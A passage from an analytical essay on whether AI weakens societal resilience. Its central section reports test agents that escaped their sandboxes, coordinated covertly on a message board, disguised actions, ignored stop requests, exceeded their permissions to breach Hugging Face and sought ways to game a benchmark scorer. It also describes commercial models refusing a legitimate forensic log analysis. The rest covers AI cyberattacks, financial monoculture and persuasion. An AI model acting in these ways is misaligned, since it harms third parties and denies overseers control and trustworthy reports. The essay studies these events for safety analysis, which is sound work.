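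CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had received it by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations and some broadcasters went off the air. Technicians had to repair many machines by hand, but nearly all were working again within about ten days.

Fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers failed, but the disruption was widespread because many airlines, hospitals and banks had bought the same program and received the same update at almost the same time. The program made each of them safer against ordinary attacks but gave them all a common point of failure.

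The outage is a useful baseline. Shared software could already spread a failure around the world before AI agents were capable of much, and people could repair the damage within days. AI would weaken these systems overall only if it made such failures more frequent, larger or harder to repair.

### Simulated attacks on networks

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests from April 2026. The institute, a British government body, had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

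A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the same network in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which concerns industrial equipment, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between three successes and six could be due to chance, but the earlier version of Mythos Preview had never completed the second simulation.

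The institute also tracks the length of the longest tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. Only six of the institute's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, so it can't measure the newest models precisely.

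These simulations are easier than real attacks. The networks are small and undefended, they lack common security tools, and the model starts with access to them. There is also no penalty for setting off an alarm. If real defenders had a 5% chance of catching the model at each of the 32 steps, a 30% success rate would fall to about 6%. An attacker who tried 100 similar companies could still expect to take over about six of them, and AI makes additional attempts cheap.

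Less is known about AI attacks on industrial equipment. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports on tests by Frenos, a security company, which asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. The three best commercial models produced workable plans about 90% of the time. The best downloadable American model did so 5% of the time, and the best downloadable foreign model 36%. Some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. Frenos said the study did not show that AI could carry out such an attack without human direction. In a real attack in January 2026, intruders at a Mexican water utility used Claude to find its monitoring screens but failed to reach the controls.

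### AI attacks on real infrastructure

By November 2026 criminals and other attackers were using AI agents against real organisations. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of the first five such attacks confirmed in Switzerland succeeded. Three of the five targeted critical infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded. According to the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты взломали критическую инфраструктуру Швейцарии* (2026), neither breach seriously disrupted the operator's services. The success rate is weak evidence about AI agents in general, because defenders are less likely to notice or report failed attacks.

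The agents relied on familiar weaknesses such as leaked passwords and badly configured systems. The United States Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has observed the same pattern. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* describes a 30 November alert in which CISA said it had responded to numerous such attacks on government bodies and infrastructure. According to CISA, the AI tools let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try more ways into each, but hadn't changed the attackers' methods or the flaws they exploit.

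In the risk formula, the tools mainly make the hazard more frequent, so this evidence supports calling AI a vulnerability amplifier less than it may seem to. The weaknesses are old ones that organisations have failed to fix. Fixing them would make an organisation safer against both human attackers and AI agents, which is the kind of general remedy that the Cambridge researchers look for.

### Whether repairs keep up

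AI developers are also trying to use their models to help defenders. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected companies access to Claude Mythos to search for flaws, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Mythos reportedly found thousands of high-severity flaws during its early preview (The Blaze, *Google and FBI warn the public*, 2026). The number fixed matters more than the number found, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a patch and users install it.

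A patch can also help attackers, since comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. Google's threat researchers warn that attackers now use AI to automate this work. For example, a hospital that needs 14 days to test and install a patch is safe if attackers need 20 days to turn the patch into an attack, but it is exposed for 13 days if AI cuts their work to one day. If AI also helps defenders find ten times as many flaws, the hospital has ten times as many patches to install and will probably take longer over each. Finding flaws faster should eventually make software safer, but it could leave organisations that are slow to install patches worse off for years.

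*Swiss cyber chief* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to install critical patches within 24 hours. That would close most of the gap but leave less time for testing, and the CrowdStrike outage showed what can happen when an undetected mistake reaches everyone at once. Organisations could reduce that danger by installing each patch on a few machines first, even within a day.

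Defenders also need to respond quickly once a machine is infected. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after first infecting a machine. People can't respond to every alert in eight minutes, so some of the response will have to be automatic. This makes defenders dependent on AI as well, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an early example of the difficulties.

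### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that developers around the world share. The attack on it grew out of an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents can break into software. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do.

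Each agent worked in a sandbox that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and from other agents. But all the sandboxes could reach the same service for downloading software. OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to that service and to training runs in May, two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the service asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, and by 26 May some had found a way through the service to the internet.

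OpenAI acknowledges that it had several chances to stop this. One of its teams noticed some of the messages and the internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led security staff to the message board, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. By 4 July the agents were so active that the shared service broke down. OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The company rebuilt it and blocked the flaw the agents had used. The managers responsible didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating, and testing resumed on 7 July.

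Rebuilding the service erased the messages but not what the model had learned. OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when the first message board existed. On 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks found a new way to leave messages, and soon found a new flaw that let them reach the internet.

On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed online and posted them for the others. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data. Hundreds of agents then joined in. They ran commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private collections of code, and obtained more passwords and some internal data. They went from controlling one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

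Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out on 13 July. When it announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI didn't know either, and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Meanwhile, agents were breaking further into OpenAI's research systems. An alert there on 19 July led OpenAI to the cause, and it disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July.

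Hugging Face had used AI to detect the attack and wanted it to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. The commercial models it first tried refused because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Filters meant to make AI less hazardous had therefore slowed the response to an attack by AI. The company found no sign that the agents had altered the public models and datasets it hosts.

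### What the agents were trying to achieve

OpenAI invited three researchers to examine what the agents had done and why. Two were from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) attribute about 95% of the activity to an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. Most of the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, run in this case with reduced safeguards.

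Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task without doing it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym, which led them to expect that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

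Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on the search for ready-made solutions. In both accounts, the agents wanted to pass the test, and the attack did not improve their scores. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the attacker "wasn't trying to break things".

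Even so, some of the behaviour went well beyond ordinary cheating. Agents divided the work among themselves, and some collected passwords and access in case they were useful to the group later. Others risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues found disguised actions in at least 96 of the about 1,300 records they examined. These were small tests, however, aimed at the scorer and seldom at people.

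The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One stopped because it had no permission to attack a real company, then continued when another agent posted a "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some refused to take part and left the board. At times, agents also interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to stop.

### Hazard, vulnerability and amplification at Hugging Face

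The hazard was a large number of capable agents that would break rules to pass a test. Training had encouraged this. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computer system became more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that successful cheating was sometimes rewarded. This fits Christiano's worry that training teaches models to pursue high scores.

The main vulnerability was the shared service, which connected sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. The agents used the same login for it. OpenAI also wasn't running its usual monitoring on these tests, and staff didn't pass on early warnings to the people who could have acted on them. Hugging Face had weaknesses too, including flaws in the software that processed uploaded datasets.

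The message board amplified the attack. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that among 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, the share taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of the first agent's breakthrough. Each agent's discovery became available to all the others, so the group achieved things that the investigators think even a long-running agent could not have managed alone.

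OpenAI estimates that the instructions and tools it uses in its public products could reduce agents' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The METR and Redwood researchers didn't check these estimates because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

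If the hundredfold reduction is right and applies evenly to the 700 agents that joined, about seven would still have taken part. That might have been enough to start an attack, since a single agent found both the passwords and the first way in, but seven agents would have had far less capacity to exploit it. If the sandboxes had also been properly separated, those seven couldn't have shared what they found. Isolating the agents would therefore provide protection if changing their behaviour failed, and vice versa.

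### How each side can claim the attack

People who fear an AI takeover can point out that no human told the agents to attack anyone. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. The agents sought access they hadn't been given, cooperated in secret and tried to hide what they had done. Their developer, one of the most advanced AI companies, took more than a week to discover that they had broken into another company.

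Researchers who start from the condition of society will notice that many of the failures were ordinary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. Its engineers fixed one flaw and restarted the test without understanding why the agents had been using it. Somebody had also left passwords on the internet. Similar mistakes have preceded many accidents that didn't involve AI.

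Both accounts are needed to explain the attack. Poor isolation would have done little harm if the agents had stayed within their tasks, and agents willing to cheat would have achieved much less in properly separated sandboxes. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI itself concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

The evidence for a takeover is weaker in one important respect because, as Christiano acknowledges, the agents did not aim to take over completely. That isn't entirely reassuring, since they sought passwords, computing resources and administrator rights in pursuit of a trivial goal. This behavior is a limited, real-world example of instrumental convergence.

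The attack's quick end is also weaker evidence of resilience than it seems. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process shut them down unexpectedly. Hugging Face didn't lock out the remaining agents until the following day. The attack had already lost most of its strength by then, so nobody can tell how well the company's defences would have worked otherwise.

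The independent investigation had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and couldn't question the model mainly responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to study only the days around the attack, so they did not investigate the later break-in at OpenAI or how the behaviour arose in training. They had too many records to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They found no sign that it had lied to them but weren't confident they would have noticed.

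### Other breaches by developers' own agents

Hugging Face was one of several victims of tests that went wrong. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, and it reported a fourth incident in September. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. These incidents make it hard to dismiss the attack on Hugging Face as a fault peculiar to one model, but they vary so much in severity that their total is a poor measure of the danger.

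None of these breaches, and none of the deliberate AI attacks described above, cascaded across society. The CrowdStrike outage disrupted far more people than any of them. This is partly because the agents mostly took information and left services running, and partly because relatively few other organisations stopped working when a single victim had trouble. An agent could cause a cascade if it corrupted something that thousands of organisations use, such as a popular model on Hugging Face or an update from a security company.

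An attack in October 2026 came closer to this. The FBI says attackers used an AI tool in a breach of ConnectWise, whose software many technology firms use to manage their customers' computers. The attackers then tried to log in to the accounts of more than 2,250 organisations further down the supply chain. An attempted login is much less serious than a shutdown, but the attackers had breached a shared supplier like the one through which CrowdStrike's mistake spread.

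## Evidence from financial markets, shared models and public trust

Banks rely on one another, on shared suppliers and on their customers' confidence. If AI were already making institutions weaker and more likely to fail together, finance would be a good place to look for signs, because regulators collect so much data there. Public trust matters too, because distrust causes much of the damage in Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario.

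To show that society has become less resilient, researchers would have to find that institutions now suffer more from similar shocks or take longer to recover. An experiment showing that AI can cause some harm, or a survey showing that many institutions are exposed to the same fault, would not be enough.

### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies lost about 600 points in five minutes, leaving it nearly 1,000 points (about 9%) down on the day. It regained most of those 600 points within 20 minutes.

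American regulators traced the fall to an investment fund whose program was selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster when trading was heavier, regardless of price. Other programs bought the contracts and passed them back and forth within seconds. This made trading heavier, so the fund's program sold even faster. Some researchers dispute how much of the fall this sale explains.

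The exchange's computers then paused trading in those contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Within weeks, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading in individual shares, and later limited how far a share's price can move within a few minutes.

The trading programs of 2010 were far simpler than today's AI, but they amplified a shock faster than people could intervene. The crash is therefore good evidence for that part of the accumulative hypothesis. Repair also kept pace with the damage in this case, since the market recovered the same afternoon and regulators made a repeat less likely.

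A five-second pause helped because the problem was speed. A pause would not fix a mistake that builds up for years, such as banks' misjudgment of mortgage risk before the 2008 financial crisis. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) compares that episode to a possible future where many banks use the same flawed AI components and misjudge the same loans. By the time losses appeared, the bad loans would already be on the banks' books.

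### Dependence on a few suppliers

In its 2024 report on AI, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, identified reliance on a few outside suppliers as a key vulnerability. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025) describes a further report, from October 2025, for which the FSB surveyed and interviewed its member authorities. The Star's *AI's growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up* (2025) reports that regulators were still at an "early stage" of tracking the risks and had significant gaps in their data.

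Britain has some of the better data. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, survey firms about AI every two years. The table draws on the law firm Lewis Silkin's summaries of the last two surveys (Lewis Silkin, 2024; Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey*, 2026).

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
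| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI uses or systems that come from outside suppliers | about 33% | 39% |
| Three largest cloud providers' share | 73% | 79% |
| Three largest model providers' share | 44% | 54% |

Every figure has risen, but some of the increase may not be real. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between surveys, and that only 105 of the 196 firms answered the full questionnaire in 2026.

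Only 24% of firms surveyed said they understood their suppliers' AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article on the survey. Many firms called their cloud suppliers critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving one.

Financial regulators use some of the same AI models as the firms they supervise. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), an international survey, found that 76% of financial firms and 48% of regulators used models from OpenAI. A regulator that checks a bank's work with the same model the bank used may miss the same mistake. But 57% of the firms used Google's models and 35% used Anthropic's, so many must have more than one supplier.

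These surveys show that a faulty update to a popular model could reach many banks on the same day, as CrowdStrike's update did. Whether the update would stop banks from working depends on what they let the model do, and so far they are cautious. Although 80% of firms that completed the full survey had deployed AI agents, only 2% gave them broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to carry out trades, start payments or make similarly important decisions, even counting planned uses.

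Regulators have not reported a loss of resilience. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a parliamentary committee that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risks were likely to grow, perhaps rapidly. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee was more worried in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published that November. It thought AI was making cyberattacks and technical failures a more prominent threat to financial stability, and was tying firms together through common technologies and suppliers. It still judged the British system resilient, because turmoil in some markets that year had spread little to others.

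The committee was also concerned about the borrowing that pays for AI. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the committee's estimate that the largest technology companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from financially sound companies. If investors lost faith in AI's profits, lenders could suffer even if every AI system worked as intended. Railways and the early internet created similar vulnerabilities, and making AI systems safer wouldn't remove this one.

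### Whether trading programs would act together

Banks and investment funds worry about AI traders partly because a group of programs can misbehave without being told to. Researchers at the Wharton School simulated a market in which AI programs traded with each other. 凤凰网 reports that the programs didn't communicate but could end up manipulating prices by repeatedly reacting to each other's trades. The Bank of England's committee has raised the worse possibility that a program might learn that market crises are profitable for it and trade in ways that make them more likely.

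*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* tested whether a group of language models makes better judgements than one. In a prediction market, traders bet on whether an event will happen, and the price shows what they collectively expect. Such markets work well when traders make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), a market of ten agents running on the same model answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, with a margin of error of 5.2 points. A single agent answered 70.2% correctly. The gap is within the margin of error, but the market did no better than the single agent because its agents tended to be right or wrong together.

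A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters to which such a group is equivalent. If *N* is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the average correlation between agents, ρ, is 0, ten agents are equivalent to ten independent forecasters. When the researchers ran agents one at a time, those on the same model had an average correlation of about 0.68, which makes ten agents equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more agents hardly helps, because this effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.5 here.

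*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) identifies the same danger in the AI-run investment system it describes. The system has 21 agents that each build a portfolio by a different method, but if all the agents use one language model, their shared errors could turn the 21 methods into "a single hidden bet". Ordinary mathematical programs calculate the portfolios, which limits the problem to the steps where language models judge the results. The paper suggests mixing models from several developers.

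The experiments show what AI traders can do in artificial markets, but real markets also contain people, circuit breakers and firms that profit by betting against a crowd. In April 2026 the Bank of England was working with foreign counterparts on simulations to find out when AI agents would herd, or all buy or sell together.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Shared mistakes can be dangerous even if AI makes no more mistakes than people do. Suppose ten banks each have a 10% chance of badly misjudging a new kind of loan. On average, one bank gets it wrong. If their judgements are independent, the chance that five or more get it wrong is about 0.16%. If all ten rely on the same model, the average is still one, but there is a 10% chance that every bank gets it wrong. A regulator who examined each bank separately would find the same 10% risk in both cases.

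Using models from different companies would help only if those models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two public collections of multiple-choice results. In the first, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Models guessing at random among the three wrong answers would have agreed a third of the time. In the second collection, which covered 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guesses.

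Models from the same developer or with the same basic design made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for both factors. Competition to build the best model may therefore make the leading models less useful as checks on one another.

In another study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) answered 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. By the formula above, the three together would count as about 1.2 independent forecasters.

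That result probably overstates the problem. The study measured error as the difference between the forecast probability and what happened. Three people who correctly gave every coin toss a 50% chance would make the same error on each toss, so their errors would have a correlation of 1 even if they had never met. Some of the correlation comes from events that nobody could have predicted. The models may also have seen some of the outcomes during training.

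Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that measured similarity depends on what the researcher counts as independent, and on which models and questions are compared. Random guessing is a weak baseline for a multiple-choice test because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If the most tempting one attracts 70% of those who answer wrongly and the other two attract 15% each, two independent test-takers would agree on 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15², or about 54%, of the questions they both got wrong. That is close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues found.

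A second model that gives the same plausible wrong answer is little help to a bank that wants a second opinion, and the reason the models agree hardly matters. But to show that AI makes society more uniform than before, researchers would have to compare the models with the people they replace. Loan officers read the same news and often copy one another, and before 2008 many of them made the same mistake without AI. The studies of shared errors show that checking one model against another, an important safeguard, is less reliable than the number of AI companies suggests, but not that banks or employers have become less resilient by adopting AI.

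Similarity between models can bring benefits as well as harms. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which language models ranked real CVs. When each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, even though the firms used a variety of models. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, however. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found a job got closer to their first choice when all the firms used the same model. Firms hired the best people when they used the newest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed the effect of their more similar errors.

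Shared errors also matter for the argument about takeover, because several defences discussed earlier rely on one AI system to catch another that misbehaves. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting developers may overstate how diverse a group of models is, and that similar agents may be poor at overseeing one another. This supports the LessWrong objection that many AI companies may offer little more protection than one.

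### AI as a persuader

Institutions also depend on what people believe about them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, since revised) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments on 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those after a neutral chat about something else.

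The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in most groups. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion contest | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
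| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

No individual persuader in the first two experiments reliably beat the AI. Even the 43 debaters who returned for about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, finished 4.1 points behind it.

The AI's lead came from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

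In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

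How much this matters depends on how often people talk to persuasive AI. If the effect fades at a steady rate, someone who has one such conversation a year would level off at about 14 points, barely more than after the first. With one a month, simply adding up the remaining effects gives about 74 points. That is far too high, because someone who already agrees has little room left to change, but it shows why the effect of a single conversation is a poor guide to the effect of daily use. Hackenburg and colleagues say future research should test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

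The experiments show that AI can change people's opinions, but they involved paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes on a conversation, and few voters would give a campaign that long. If AI held such conversations with 5% of a country's voters, average agreement across the electorate would be about 0.6 points higher at first and 0.1 points higher ten months later. The experiments measured opinions about policies, which can change without any loss of trust in courts, scientists or elections.

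### Elections and trust outside the laboratory

Real campaigns have usually had small effects. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had an average effect of about zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite 59 randomised experiments on political advertising that found small effects whatever the message or audience. Both results show how hard it is to change votes when people already have firm loyalties and pay little attention, though neither covers conversations with today's AI.

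Fabricated recordings have reached voters too. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a call imitating President Biden's voice that urged them not to vote in the state's primary election. Biden won easily, even though his name was not on the ballot, and regulators later fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million. The case shows that institutions can respond to such fakes, but not how many people stayed at home because of the call or whether anyone now trusts genuine recordings less.

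Trust in institutions had also fallen in some countries long before AI could write convincing text. In the early 1960s, about three-quarters of Americans told pollsters that they trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time. By 2010, fewer than a third did. Any further fall would fit MISTER, but it would be weak evidence that AI was responsible, because it could have many other causes, such as inflation, war or scandal.

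### Where AI may strengthen institutions

The same abilities can support institutions. Experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories as well as into them. Cheap persuasion might also help a small charity compete with a rich one. But some models in the Hackenburg study made far less accurate claims than the human persuaders did, so people who talked to those models may have ended up worse informed.

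In the 2024 British survey, 64% of financial firms were using AI to detect fraud or planned to. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) states that AI is already improving fraud detection and risk management. This is plausible, since AI can check far more payments than people can, but the number of firms using a tool doesn't show how much money it saves. Criminals also use AI to imitate customers and write convincing messages. An FCA official told Parliament in October 2026 that financial crime costs Britain roughly £15 billion a year. A fall in that total would be better evidence that AI is helping than the number of frauds banks catch.

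AI could also make markets steadier. Funds that understood their risks better would be less likely to have to sell everything in a crisis, and investments tailored to each client might make investors' behaviour less alike. The Bank of England's committee considers both possible. *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the committee could not decide whether better AI favoured attackers or defenders of financial systems.

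### Measuring the net effect

The benefits occur every day, so they are easier to observe than the dangers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI saves a country's banks £2 billion a year in fraud but adds a 1% yearly chance of a crisis costing £300 billion. The expected cost of the crisis is £3 billion a year, so AI does more harm than good. Yet there is a 90% chance of no such crisis in ten years, in which case the record would show £20 billion of savings and no losses. If the yearly chance were 0.5%, the expected cost would be only £1.5 billion a year and AI would be worth having, but ten years without a crisis would barely help anyone tell which case they were in.

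Researchers therefore need data on smaller events. The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to serious AI failures and near misses, which should be common enough to count. Regulators would also need to know which model version each bank uses for which decisions, to see how many banks a single fault would affect. Banks could test how long they take to switch suppliers or go back to working by hand. If those times grew as banks adopted AI, that would be direct evidence of lost resilience.

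A fair comparison also requires institutions that have not adopted AI or that adopted it later. Researchers could follow similar banks through the same market shock and compare their losses and recovery times. They could also give human loan officers and AI models the same applications, then check which group's mistakes are more alike.

To measure AI's effect on public trust, researchers would need to survey the same people repeatedly, before and after they begin using AI or encounter a convincing fake. Random assignment would help separate AI's effect from that of other news. For instance, researchers could give some volunteers a year's access to an AI assistant and others none, then ask both groups how much they trust their courts, doctors and election officials. A year would also be long enough to show whether small changes in opinion fade, as they did after a single conversation, or add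 up.

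## What each view says should be done

Governments and AI companies will have to make many decisions before anyone finishes such studies. People who expect a takeover mostly want to change how companies build AI, or stop them from building some systems. Those who worry about accumulating damage mostly want to strengthen the banks, power grids and governments that AI might weaken. The table sorts the main proposals by the part of the risk they address.

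| Measure | Acts mainly on | Intended effect | View that favours it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Hazard | AI systems pursue what people intend | Decisive |
| Limits on training, and pauses | Hazard | Dangerous systems arrive later or never | Decisive |
| Licensing | Hazard | Only developers that meet safety standards build the most capable systems | Decisive |
| International monitoring | Hazard | No country or company can secretly race ahead | Decisive |
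| Isolating AI agents | Exposure | A misbehaving agent can reach fewer other systems | Both |
| Limits on automating important decisions | Exposure | Fewer services depend on an AI system's judgement | Both |
| Redundancy and manual fallback | Vulnerability | Services continue when an AI system fails | Accumulative |
| Diverse suppliers | Vulnerability | One fault disables fewer organisations | Accumulative |
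| Monitoring by sector | Vulnerability | Regulators notice growing weakness in time to act | Accumulative |
| Incident reporting | Amplification | One organisation's failure warns the others | Both |
| Circuit breakers and recovery plans | Amplification | People stop a failure from spreading | Accumulative |

Several measures could go in more than one row. For example, a licence might require a company to isolate its agents, which would reduce exposure as well as the hazard.

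### Slowing AI development

The main reason for the other measures against the hazard is that alignment research may not succeed before companies build systems capable of a takeover. A government could cap the computing power used in training or require a licence for the largest training runs. Other countries would want proof that everyone was following the limits. Kasirzadeh compares the controls needed against decisive risk with those on nuclear weapons. The AI controls would include international monitoring of advanced development, strict rules for developers and joint emergency plans.

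In 2026 two leading companies slowed down without such a law. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model learns from scored attempts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also held back its largest planned training run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

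OpenAI used much of the time to isolate its models and watch them more closely. It removed shared services that agents might exploit, and it now automatically checks everything a monitored model produces. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. The July agents took hours to spread through Hugging Face's servers, so a response that fast could have contained much of the damage. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power an activity needs.

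Most of these changes reduce exposure. Two weeks was enough time to repair some of the servers, though many projects had to wait longer, and far too little to solve alignment.

OpenAI paused training of its latest models again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI develops. But OpenAI itself decides when its safeguards are good enough, and its rivals don't have to wait. The business news site PYMNTS had contrasted OpenAI with Meta in August under the title *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. President Trump said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on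 brakes".

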